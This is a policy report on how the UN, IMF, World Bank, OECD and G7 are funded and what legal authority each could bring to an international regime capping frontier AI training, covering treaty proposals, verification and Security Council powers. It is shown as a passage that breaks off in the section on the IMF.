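# Funding and authority of the UN, IMF, World Bank, OECD and G7/G8 in global AI governance

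## The five bodies and the basic terms

Global AI governance is the mix of laws, standards and institutions through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Some proposals go well beyond shared principles and call for an international arrangement to limit how companies and states develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Since a new organisation can take years to negotiate, many of these proposals assign tasks to existing bodies, chiefly the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Group of Seven (G7), which was the G8 while Russia took part.

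Almost every country belongs to the UN, the IMF and the World Bank, while the OECD has 38 members and the G7 is a yearly round of meetings with no staff of its own. Each body's ability to act on AI depends largely on who funds it and what its members have agreed it can require of them.

### Who belongs and who decides

The UN has 193 member states and the widest remit of the five, including peace and security, human rights and development. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, which sets the budget and passes resolutions, most of which are not binding. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. It has 15 members, and the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its decisions. A permanent Secretariat under the Secretary-General does the daily work. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according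 to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), a news summary of research for the US Congress. Peacekeeping and agencies such as the World Health Organization have separate budgets.

The IMF's job is to keep the international monetary system stable. It lends to governments in economic crisis, regularly reviews each member's economy and policies (called surveillance), and trains officials. Its membership has grown from 30 countries in 1945 to 191, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Ultimate power lies with a Board of Governors, mostly finance ministers and central bank heads, who leave ordinary business to an Executive Board of 25 directors. Each member has a quota, a financial commitment that broadly reflects the size of its economy, and a larger quota brings more votes. The United States has 16.49%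 of the votes, the largest share and enough to block major policy changes alone. The IMF employs about 3,100 people. Its directors approved a net administrative budget of $1.6 billion for the financial year that began in May 2026, according to the IMF's *FY2027-FY2029 Medium-Term Budget* (2026).

The World Bank finances development in low- and middle-income countries through two main lending arms. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) has 189 members and lends mostly to middle-income countries. The International Development Association (IDA) has 175 members and gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. Each approved about $40 billion of new projects in the 2025 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2025). The Bank has the same two-tier structure as the IMF, with governors above 25 directors, and its members'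 votes also depend on their financial contributions. The United States held 16.05% of IBRD votes in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page. The Bank has some 20,000 employees, far more than the IMF, and more than 140 offices.

The IMF and the World Bank are formally specialised agencies of the UN, but they are legally independent, with their own constitutions, members and money, as the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. The General Assembly therefore cannot give either of them a new task just by voting for it. Their voting shares also change slowly. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, and it now has the largest gap between economic weight and votes of any member of either institution. This matters for AI because China is one of the two countries whose participation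 is needed for limits on frontier systems to have much effect.

The OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies that collects statistics, compares national policies and drafts common standards. Its 38 member countries send ambassadors to a Council, which oversees its work and normally acts by consensus. A permanent secretariat in Paris serves the members. The OECD reports a 2024 budget of €352 million, about a tenth of the UN's regular budget. China and India are not members, though the OECD works with both.

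The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part fully but does not count as one of the seven. The leaders of six of these countries first met in 1975 to discuss the economic troubles that followed the oil embargo, and Canada joined a year later. The group has no charter and takes no formal votes. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), it also has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, and the country holding the yearly presidency hosts the summit and provides the resources for the work. France held the presidency in 2026 and the United States has it in 2027. G7 members produced about 45% of world output in 2025, according to an estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*. Their leaders did not agree a final joint communiqué at either of the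 last two summits.

Russia formally joined in 1998, which made the group the G8. After Russia moved to annex Crimea in March 2014, the other seven leaders announced in the G7's *The Hague Declaration* (2014) that they would not attend the summit planned for Sochi and would meet in Brussels without Russia. They suspended their own participation in the G8 "until Russia changes course", although this is usually described as Russia's suspension. The group had no charter and therefore no procedure for expelling a member, so the seven could exclude Russia simply by meeting without it. The group has met as the G7 ever since. US President Donald Trump has called for Russia's return, and RIA Novosti's *Трамп считает, что исключение России из G8 сделало группу менее влиятельной* (2026) reports that as recently as November 2026 he said its exclusion had made the group less influential.

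### What an AI control regime would have to do

In this report, an AI control regime is an international arrangement that limits the development or use of advanced AI, checks whether states and companies comply, and responds when they do not. For example, governments might agree to cap the compute (processing power) that anyone may use to train a single AI system, with ways to check compliance and respond to violations.

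They would first need evidence about what systems of a given size can do, which dangers are real, and whether compute is still a good proxy for danger as methods improve. Existing bodies already gather some of this evidence. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and the UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts with no regulatory power. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 drew on several OECD resources, including the incident monitor.

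Then someone has to set the rule by choosing the number, defining what counts as one training run, and revising both when they go out of date. Verification is a separate task and probably a more intrusive one. It could mean tracking advanced chips, inspecting data centres, or reading records that companies regard as trade secrets and governments regard as matters of national security. If inspectors find a breach, the regime needs a response, which might range from a public finding to the loss of access to chips or markets.

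It also needs a way to share benefits. A country with no frontier laboratory sees little gain in signing a cap, and if it stays outside it may attract data centres from companies that want to avoid the limit. Access to AI models, compute or training for its officials would give it a reason to join. Countries with frontier laboratories would be harder to persuade, because they would be giving up an advantage and would want to know that their rivals were doing the same.

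Several organisations can share this work. A body that is good at collecting evidence may be unsuited to inspecting a military data centre, and a development bank could help pay for benefit sharing without having a say in the rules.

### Assessed, voluntary and earmarked money

An assessed contribution is a payment that a state owes as a member, under an agreed formula. A voluntary contribution is one that a government, company or foundation chooses to make and can stop making. The donor can let the receiving body decide how to spend the money or restrict it to a stated purpose, which is called earmarking. Earmarked money often pays for good work, but it gives donors a say over priorities that they would not have through the ordinary budget. If an AI inspectorate depended on voluntary contributions, a country under inspection could withdraw its money without breaking any rule.

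The OECD uses both assessed and voluntary contributions. All members pay into the Part I budget, which was €229.9 million in 2024, under a formula that splits one portion equally and divides the rest by the size of each economy. The United States paid 18.3% of it in 2023. Part II, another €122.1 million, covers programmes that interest only some members, which share the cost. Voluntary contributions are additional, and the OECD's *Secretary-General’s Report to Ministers 2019* (2019) reports that they were equivalent to around half of the budget. The OECD also charges fees, such as the €20,500 that an associate in its partnership on AI pays.

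The IMF and the World Bank fit this scheme badly because they earn money by charging interest on loans. That income pays most of their running costs, so neither has to bill its members each year. They also receive some outside money. The IMF's *Resources* page records $276 million in external reimbursements for training and technical help in the 2025 financial year.

The two institutions can lend far more than these running costs, but neither could simply redirect that money to policing AI. The IMF's main lending account stands at $1.3 trillion, most of it credit lines from members. The IBRD has $327 billion of capital, but governments have paid in only $23 billion and have guaranteed the remaining $304 billion. The guarantees let it borrow cheaply on the bond market and lend the money on. IDA depends more on donations, which its donors meet to negotiate every three years.

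The UN's regular budget depends on assessed contributions, which are set by a formula called the scale of assessments. The guiding principle is capacity to pay, and the General Assembly revises the scale every three years on advice from a technical committee. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets out the rules for 2025 to 2027, and the calculation goes roughly as follows.

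The formula for UN members' contributions starts from each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years to limit the effect of one unusual year. Countries with heavy foreign debt get a deduction from that income. Countries whose income per head is below the world average also get a deduction, equal to 80% of the percentage gap. For example, a country at half the average has a gap of 50%, so the formula ignores 40% of its income. Every member pays at least 0.001% of the budget, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01% each, and no member pays more than 22%. Only the United States reaches the 22% ceiling, and the other members cover what it would otherwise owe.

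For 2026 the United States therefore owes 22% of the $3.45 billion regular budget (about $759 million), China 20% (about $690 million) and Japan 6.9% (about $239 million). The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's share rose by 4.75 percentage points in the latest revision and passed 20% for the first time. The G7 countries together owe about 48%, so eight countries, the G7 and China, owe more than two thirds of the budget. More than two dozen states owe the minimum, about $34,500 a year.

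Each of those states has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. The IMF's arrangement is nearly the reverse, and this difference helps explain why large contributors and small states tend to prefer different bodies for a new task. Peacekeeping has its own scale, on which the permanent members of the Security Council pay a premium for their special position. The United States pays about 26% of the peacekeeping budget and China about 24%.

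### Recommendation, duty and enforcement

Debates about AI treaties often fail to distinguish between what a body may recommend, what it may legally require, and what it can do if a state refuses. A state is free to reject a recommendation. For example, a government that is not borrowing from the IMF can ignore advice from IMF staff to reform its banks. A body has binding authority if it can impose a legal duty on a state, even if the state can still refuse in practice. Enforcement means the practical steps that penalize refusal, such as withholding money, suspending voting rights or restricting trade.

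UN dues are an example of a weakly enforced duty. In the resolution that set the current scale of dues, the General Assembly reaffirmed that all members are obliged to bear the organisation's expenses, but it could only urge them to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions". The main penalty is that a member loses its Assembly vote once it falls about two years behind, and no one can seize the money. According to Legis1, the United States was $4.26 billion in arrears at the end of September 2026, including peacekeeping.

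A government that borrows from the IMF agrees to certain policies, such as cutting its deficit, and receives the loan in instalments as it carries them out. No general rule obliges other countries to do the same. This practice, called conditionality, gives the Fund leverage over countries that need its money but very little over the countries that lead in AI. China holds $3.5 trillion in foreign exchange, as the Congressional Research Service notes, which is more than twice the IMF's main lending account and the IBRD's capital combined. The United States is the largest contributor to both institutions and does not need their loans.

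An AI agreement could have the same gap if governments accepted a clear duty to declare large training runs but gave no one the right to inspect data centres. A country can also exert pressure without a treaty, for example by refusing to export advanced chips when it controls their supply.

The last column of the table gives the strongest instrument available to each body under its present rules, whatever the subject.

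| Body | Membership | Voting rule | Main source of money | Strongest legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 193 states | One vote each in the General Assembly; five vetoes in the Security Council | Assessed contributions for the regular budget and peacekeeping | Security Council decision, binding on all members |
| IMF | 191 states | Votes weighted by quota | Income from loans and investments for running costs; members' quotas and credit lines for lending | Treaty duties of members; loan conditions for borrowers |
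| World Bank | 189 states (IBRD) | Votes weighted by financial contribution | Bonds and loan interest; donor money for IDA | Loan agreement, binding on the borrower |
| OECD | 38 states | Consensus | Assessed contributions, with large voluntary additions | Council decision, binding on members that accept it |
| G7 | 7 states, with the EU taking part | Consensus, no formal vote | The country holding the presidency | None; political commitments only |

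## Theory: which tasks need an international body, and whether it should be a new one

Governments can carry out much of an AI control regime themselves by licensing their own laboratories, testing the laboratories' models and punishing violations under national law. Researchers disagree about which tasks this leaves for an international body, and about whether states should create a new one or extend existing ones.

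### Eight functions and four model institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why national regulation may fall short. People anywhere can misuse a model built in one country, so a government that regulates only its own companies cannot fully protect its citizens. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals may also regulate less than they otherwise would. A further reason is that many countries lack the compute, internet access and trained people to benefit from AI, and companies may have little incentive to serve them.

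They divide the international work into eight functions. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building agreement about opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data.

In 2023 they found established efforts on only three of the eight. The OECD, the G7, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency) and the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments founded in 2020) were working towards agreement on opportunities and risks. Two standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, had begun to write technical norms. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, acting as individual governments, were controlling inputs by restricting sales of advanced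 chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The survey found little oversight of any kind, and it does not mention the IMF or the World Bank.

Ho and colleagues group the functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It would have little research to draw on and would face pressure from governments that wanted a particular answer. The UN has since created its Scientific Panel, which does a similar job.

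An Advanced AI Governance Agency would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could mean as little as asking states to report on themselves. The agency could also review their laws and enforcement, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would find and visit large data centres, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it. Standards could also lag behind the technology, since international standard-setting is slow and a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

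A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI systems and supply them to countries that the market serves badly. One precedent is Gavi, a partnership that helps poor countries obtain vaccines. But a general-purpose system good enough to be useful may also be dangerous if misused. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers and compute together on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would need access to companies' most valuable models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that build those models.

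The paper leaves open whether new or existing bodies should fill these roles, but it does specify two incentives for states to join. A state that stayed out could lose access to the Collaborative's technology, and members could refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. Access to AI gives the United States and China little reason to join, because they build their own. An import ban could hurt their companies, but the importing countries would have to give up some of the best models.

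In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. One model, emergency response, is not listed separately among the eight functions. They focused on new institutions because these might be better able to handle such a novel technology. They also warned that states have lately tended to extend existing rules and organisations, and that people who cite decades-old precedents often underestimate how much the world has changed.

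### Why states find it hard to cooperate

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of obstacle that remain even if governments agree that a task needs an international body. First-order cooperation problems come from rivalry between states that have no authority above them, so a government cannot be sure that others will keep their promises or be made to. AI makes this worse because the same advance can bring both economic and military gains. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate argued that US export controls were damaging the prospects for cooperation.

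Second-order cooperation problems come from dysfunction in the institutions that states created to manage their rivalry. These institutions now have more members, more complex problems and overlapping mandates. At least four bodies write technical standards for AI, so a company can choose the forum that suits it. Agreements among many states also tend to be weak. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice, and the rest faced no consequences.

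Roberts and colleagues argue that a new body would inherit the same rivalries and add another mandate to a crowded field. They prefer to strengthen the existing regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. They want these institutions to align their goals, share information and find ways to settle conflicts. Cooperation could then continue in one forum when it stalled in another.

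Their main precedent is climate policy, which came to rely more on action by many governments, cities and companies after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009. They concede that states compete more fiercely over AI, and that participants in a loose arrangement can shirk. The comparison is also weaker for limits on frontier AI, because one country's emissions cuts help whatever other countries do, while a cap on training runs is much less useful if one large laboratory elsewhere ignores it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Gradual progress in many forums may therefore work well for gathering evidence and training people but fail to produce a limit that holds.

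### A central agency, updated bodies or a regime complex

Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall have recently called for one central agency. Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that AI is moving faster than governments can legislate, that national rules are diverging, and that companies answer to too little outside authority. They also think most countries have too little say in a technology that will reshape their economies. The International Artificial Intelligence Agency they propose would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory capacity, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not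 license every model.

Many people compare such an agency to the IAEA, and critics have focused on that comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists common criticisms, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. Roberts and colleagues add that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. They also think that a central regulator would need unprecedented powers over companies, and that those companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture it.

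Supporters of strict limits reply that frontier training does have a physical bottleneck, because it takes thousands of specialised chips that, as Scher and colleagues point out, come only from a concentrated supply chain. But this bottleneck weakens over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, which far more companies could afford. A regime based on chips would have to keep lowering its thresholds or, as Scher and colleagues propose, restrict some research into better algorithms as well.

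Chesterman and Hall avoid much of this dispute by asking for less. To get around great-power rivalry, they propose starting without a universal treaty. They write that the United States and China are indispensable in the long run but should not be able to hold up the whole process at the outset. Countries such as the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and Singapore could begin with scientific institutions and willing companies. This is a good approach for an agency that gathers evidence and trains regulators, but it does not work for limits on frontier AI, because an agency without the two leading powers could not restrain their laboratories.

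Companies present a different problem because they hold both the models and much of the evidence. Chesterman observed in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by private companies, and often strongly opposed to it. He and Hall want companies to take part without controlling the process, but they do not explain what formal role companies would have.

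In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues for updating existing UN bodies rather than creating a new one. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition raises human rights questions, and unequal access to AI is a development problem. He doubts that one agency with a broad mandate could deal with all three. He wants the UN to identify where its agencies have an advantage, build up their expertise, and favour voluntary frameworks and civilian uses. To show how little states agree on, he notes that India and Russia voted against even a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and that China abstained.

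Some evidence suggests that existing organisations can divide the work without obstructing each other. *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, analysed 714 policy documents published between 2016 and March 2024 by the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO. It found the four approaches complementary and judged the OECD's the most comprehensive. The OECD also produced 363 of the documents, compared with 63 from the UN. However, published positions are weak evidence of how organisations will behave. These positions may be compatible because they are vague, and no one has had to choose between them in a dispute over a particular AI model.

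The main weakness of Nabil's approach is that if each agency looks only at its own field, no one is responsible for a general-purpose frontier model as a whole. The same model might help someone design a pathogen, break into a computer network or teach a child to read. Nabil accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions, inside or outside the UN, but he would wait until the long-term risks are clearer. Chesterman and Hall think that waiting could mean building these institutions only after a catastrophe.

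Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expect a regime complex to emerge whether or not anyone would have chosen it. They think AI has too many uses, and the great powers compete too hard, for a single body to manage it. They also see advantages in choosing members to suit the task. For example, almost every country could agree on principles, while a small group of like-minded states adopted stricter standards.

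Klein and Patrick acknowledge that no one coordinates a regime complex, so it can have gaps and duplication, and a state that dislikes one institution can set up a rival. They would reduce these risks by negotiating shared principles early and including China in some of the forums. This may keep the parties talking, but it does not settle what happens when a state breaks a rule.

Their most concrete answer to that question comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering. The FATF rates countries' laws, and banks tend to reduce their business with countries on its blacklist. The IMF and the Security Council later accepted its standards. Klein and Patrick suggest that a similar body could rate how well countries regulate AI, so that companies would hesitate to operate or invest in countries with the weakest rules. A poor rating can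 damage a country that depends on foreign banks, but it would probably do less to one that already had capital, chips and the best AI companies.

### Treaty designs

A framework convention is a treaty that fixes shared goals and procedures and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements, known as protocols. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose one for AI in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks and would sort AI systems into four tiers:

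- Systems with negligible global risk would need no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the next tier, where the risk is higher but still tolerable.
- No one could develop a system with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

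The protocol would have a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. A core group of states could start it, although membership should eventually be universal. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not assign any role to the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD or the G7, but they say that states could adapt existing bodies for these roles or create new ones.

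The scheme depends on placing each system in the right tier. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate. That helps with borderline cases, but Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that tests of AI models cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

Thresholds based on compute are easier to measure, but there is little agreement on where to set them. In the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation would start at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations used in training), a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would have states meet at least yearly to revise the threshold, while other researchers think it may need revision every couple of months. Few intergovernmental bodies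 could negotiate that quickly, so states would probably have to delegate the revisions to experts.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A much stricter draft by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. An Executive Council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a new technical body would coordinate verification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement did not exist when they wrote.

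Both of these 2025 drafts place the central powers outside the five bodies. A proposal from November 2026 gives the UN a more definite part. At a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the UN's annual meeting on AI governance, to build cooperation, including common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). States would then negotiate the rules at the UN, which is a much smaller role for it than inspecting data centres or punishing violations.

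The table compares the main designs on three practical points. "Open" means that the proposal does not settle the matter.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency (Chesterman and Hall) | A coalition of willing states at first, with scientists, companies and civil society taking part | Open | Open; it can stay outside |
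| Updated UN bodies (Nabil) | Members of each agency | Open | Nothing, since the frameworks are voluntary |
| Regime complex (Klein and Patrick) | Members of each institution separately | Governments, development banks and private donors for benefit sharing; otherwise open | Peer pressure, and possibly a poor rating that deters investors |
| Framework convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | The parties, with a council for key decisions | Open | Possible sanctions, and loss of access to computing power |
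| US–China agreement (Scher and colleagues) | An Executive Council in which the leading powers hold vetoes | Members, through assessed contributions | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of its AI projects |

These designs cover funding in surprisingly little detail, given how much an inspector's independence depends on it. There is also a trade-off between being easy to set up and being able to deal with states that refuse to take part. A coalition can set up an advisory agency without the United States or China, but that agency has no leverage over a state that stays out. The designs with serious penalties need both governments to act together, and either could make the arrangement collapse by leaving.

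### Matching tasks to bodies

Either the OECD or the UN could plausibly provide the evidence. Roberts and colleagues suggested the OECD as a stopgap because it already produces indicators and comparisons that governments use. Its weakness is legitimacy, since China and most developing countries are not members. Roberts and colleagues would reduce this problem by having the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, commission the work, as it has done on international tax. The UN's Scientific Panel now offers a more direct solution, because it can give every country the same assessment. A sensible division would leave measurement and incident tracking largely to the OECD and the shared assessment to the UN. Neither has an automatic right to see companies' unreleased models, and Klein and Patrick argue that any scientific body would need standing arrangements with the companies to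 get that access.

More than one body probably needs to set standards. Maas and Villalobos note that clubs such as the OECD and the G7 can often move faster because their members already hold similar views. Klein and Patrick would have the UN set minimum standards that almost everyone can accept, with the ITU collecting countries' AI regulations in one place. The G7 could meanwhile pursue stricter standards and review how countries apply its Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The risk is that China and its partners would respond with their own standards. A cap on training runs has to bind both sides, so a G7 standard could at most serve as a first draft.

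The World Bank looks like the best institution to handle much of the work on benefit sharing. It helped found Gavi in 2000, and Klein and Patrick propose a similar partnership for AI that would include development banks. Nabil also names the Bank as a possible partner for the UN. The Barbados summit called on financial institutions, among others, to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Ho and colleagues object that access alone may achieve little where people lack infrastructure, education or local businesses that can use the technology. If they are right, the case for the Bank is stronger, because it already lends for such things.

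Supplying AI to more countries also raises the risk of misuse. Klein and Patrick expect donors to insist on safeguards, loosely modelled on the bargain that gives states access to civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections. They warn that strict conditions could push countries to get AI from China instead. Safeguards would therefore work best if the United States and China applied similar ones.

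Legal authority over sanctions belongs to the Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto sanctions against themselves. The Council has also been cautious in discussing AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Council meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, all without a vote. The Council might still act against a smaller state if all five permanent members felt threatened. Otherwise, pressure would have to come from governments that control chips or large markets.

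The IMF has the smallest role in these proposals. Its acceptance of FATF standards suggests that, if states created credible AI ratings, IMF staff could consider them where weak regulation threatened a country's financial stability. The Fund would then be reinforcing another body's judgement.

None of the five is well suited to verification. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies to help find chips, and on inspectors with continuing physical access to them. Economists and diplomats cannot do that work, and states are unlikely to let an organisation near their data centres without strong guarantees for their secrets. Better technology might eventually make inspections less intrusive, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools not yet ready for this use, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that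 a training run followed the rules. The UN could host negotiations for a specialised inspectorate and give it a legal link to the Security Council, as the IAEA has, but the inspectorate would have to be new.

None of the five is an obvious host for a joint laboratory for frontier development or safety research either. Nabil thinks technologically advanced countries, or a government-funded consortium of companies and research institutions, would run a CERN-style centre better than the UN.

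## Legal texts: what each body can require of states

Whether an existing body could take on part of an AI control regime depends first on its founding treaty. Suppose, for example, that governments want every state to report each AI training run above 10²⁵ operations, the highest starting threshold in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. Each report would name the developer, the data centre and the compute used, and would reach an international office within 30 days. Almost any AI control regime would need at least this much, because inspectors cannot check a cap on training runs without knowing which runs have taken place.

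Treaties generally place duties on states rather than on companies. A government that accepted a duty to report AI training runs would have to pass a law requiring laboratories and data centres to report to it, and then forward the information. A company that hid a training run would be breaking national law, and the question under the treaty would be whether its government had done enough to find out.

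### The General Assembly can make members pay but not report

Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to members or to the Security Council. Its recommendations can cover disarmament and arms regulation (Article 11). The Assembly can also start studies and encourage the development of international law (Article 13), which is how many treaties begin. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a dispute or situation while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks.

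Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members, who then have a legal duty to pay. Budget decisions need two thirds of the members present and voting, or 129 votes if all 193 take part. Article 22 lets the Assembly set up subsidiary bodies. It could therefore create an AI reporting office and require every member, including the United States and China, to help pay for it, but it could not require any of them to report to it.

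Any member of the UN General Assembly could propose a resolution asking states to report large training runs. It would need a simple majority to pass, or two thirds if the Assembly treated it as a recommendation on international peace and security. The resolution would not bind states or companies, and a government that ignored it would face no penalty. It could still be useful if the Assembly agreed on a standard reporting form, which willing governments could write into their own laws and a later treaty could adopt.

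### The Security Council and the veto

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then call on the parties to take provisional steps (Article 40) and order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers these measures inadequate, it can take military action (Article 42).

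The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Security Council could decide that secret training of very dangerous AI systems is one. Article 2(7), which generally keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, would not block enforcement measures against such training. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter override those in other treaties, so a government could not cite a trade agreement as a reason to keep supplying chips to a sanctioned country.

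A decision of this kind needs nine of the 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members, although in practice a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. Under Article 27, the parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully. No such rule applies to coercive measures, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. It can also veto its own suspension or expulsion from the UN, because the Assembly can take either step only on the Council's recommendation.

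The Security Council is also responsible for regulating armaments under Article 26 of the UN Charter, but under that article it can only draw up plans to submit to member states. It would therefore have to find a threat to the peace before it could impose a binding rule on AI.

### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

For most of its history, the Council used its binding powers on particular countries and conflicts. That changed in September 2001, when it responded to the 11 September attacks by unanimously adopting Resolution 1373. The resolution required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It named no country and had no end date. The Council also set up a committee of its 15 members to monitor compliance and called on every state to report to the committee within 90 days.

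Resolution 1540, also unanimous, followed in April 2004. It aimed to keep terrorists and other private actors from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States had to outlaw such activity, track and protect sensitive materials, and control their export. The Council again created a committee and called for reports, this time within six months.

Lawyers and governments disagree about whether the Charter allows the Council to make general law in this way. Critics read Chapter VII as a power to deal with particular crises. They argue that general rules need a treaty, because a state can decline to join a treaty but cannot opt out of a Council decision. In the debate before Resolution 1540, India warned that a legislative role for the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected that such a small body, with five vetoes, did not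 represent the states it would bind, but it voted for the resolution.

Critics also worry that no court routinely reviews what the Council does. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether a resolution was lawful, but the answer would be an advisory opinion that the Council could disregard.

Supporters reply that Article 39 leaves the Council to decide what counts as a threat, and that a threat need not come from one identifiable country. They also argue that a resolution can bind states faster than a treaty. The UN had adopted a treaty against terrorist financing in 1999, but only four states had ratified it by the time of the attacks. Resolution 1373 made many of the treaty's provisions binding on all states at once.

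Nearly every UN member has since submitted reports under both resolutions, which favours the supporters' position. But those resolutions targeted private groups that no permanent member wanted to protect. A rule on frontier AI would mainly affect companies that the United States and China regard as national assets, so both would have much more reason to object.

If they did agree, the Council could use the same model for training runs. Any Council member could propose a resolution, and another state or the Secretary-General could first bring the matter to the Council's attention. The resolution would bind all 193 UN members, whose governments would have to impose the duty on companies. The Council could also order states to freeze a particular company's assets, as it does for those on its terrorism sanctions lists.

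Even so, a firm duty to report would go further than either precedent. In both resolutions the Council "decided" that states must pass the necessary laws, but used the weaker "called upon" for reporting. The Council could impose penalties up to a complete break in trade, but only on a state that had neither a veto nor a permanent member willing to use one on its behalf.

### The IMF: information, surveillance and loan conditions

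Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement allows the IMF to require members to supply whatever information it considers necessary for its activities, including at least figures on gold and foreign exchange, trade, investment, national income and prices. But members do not have to supply so much detail "that the affairs of individuals or corporations are disclosed", and a report on a single AI training run would almost inevitably disclose such affairs. The IMF could perhaps ask for national totals, such as imports of AI chips or investment in data centres, if it could show that these mattered to its work on trade and financial stability.

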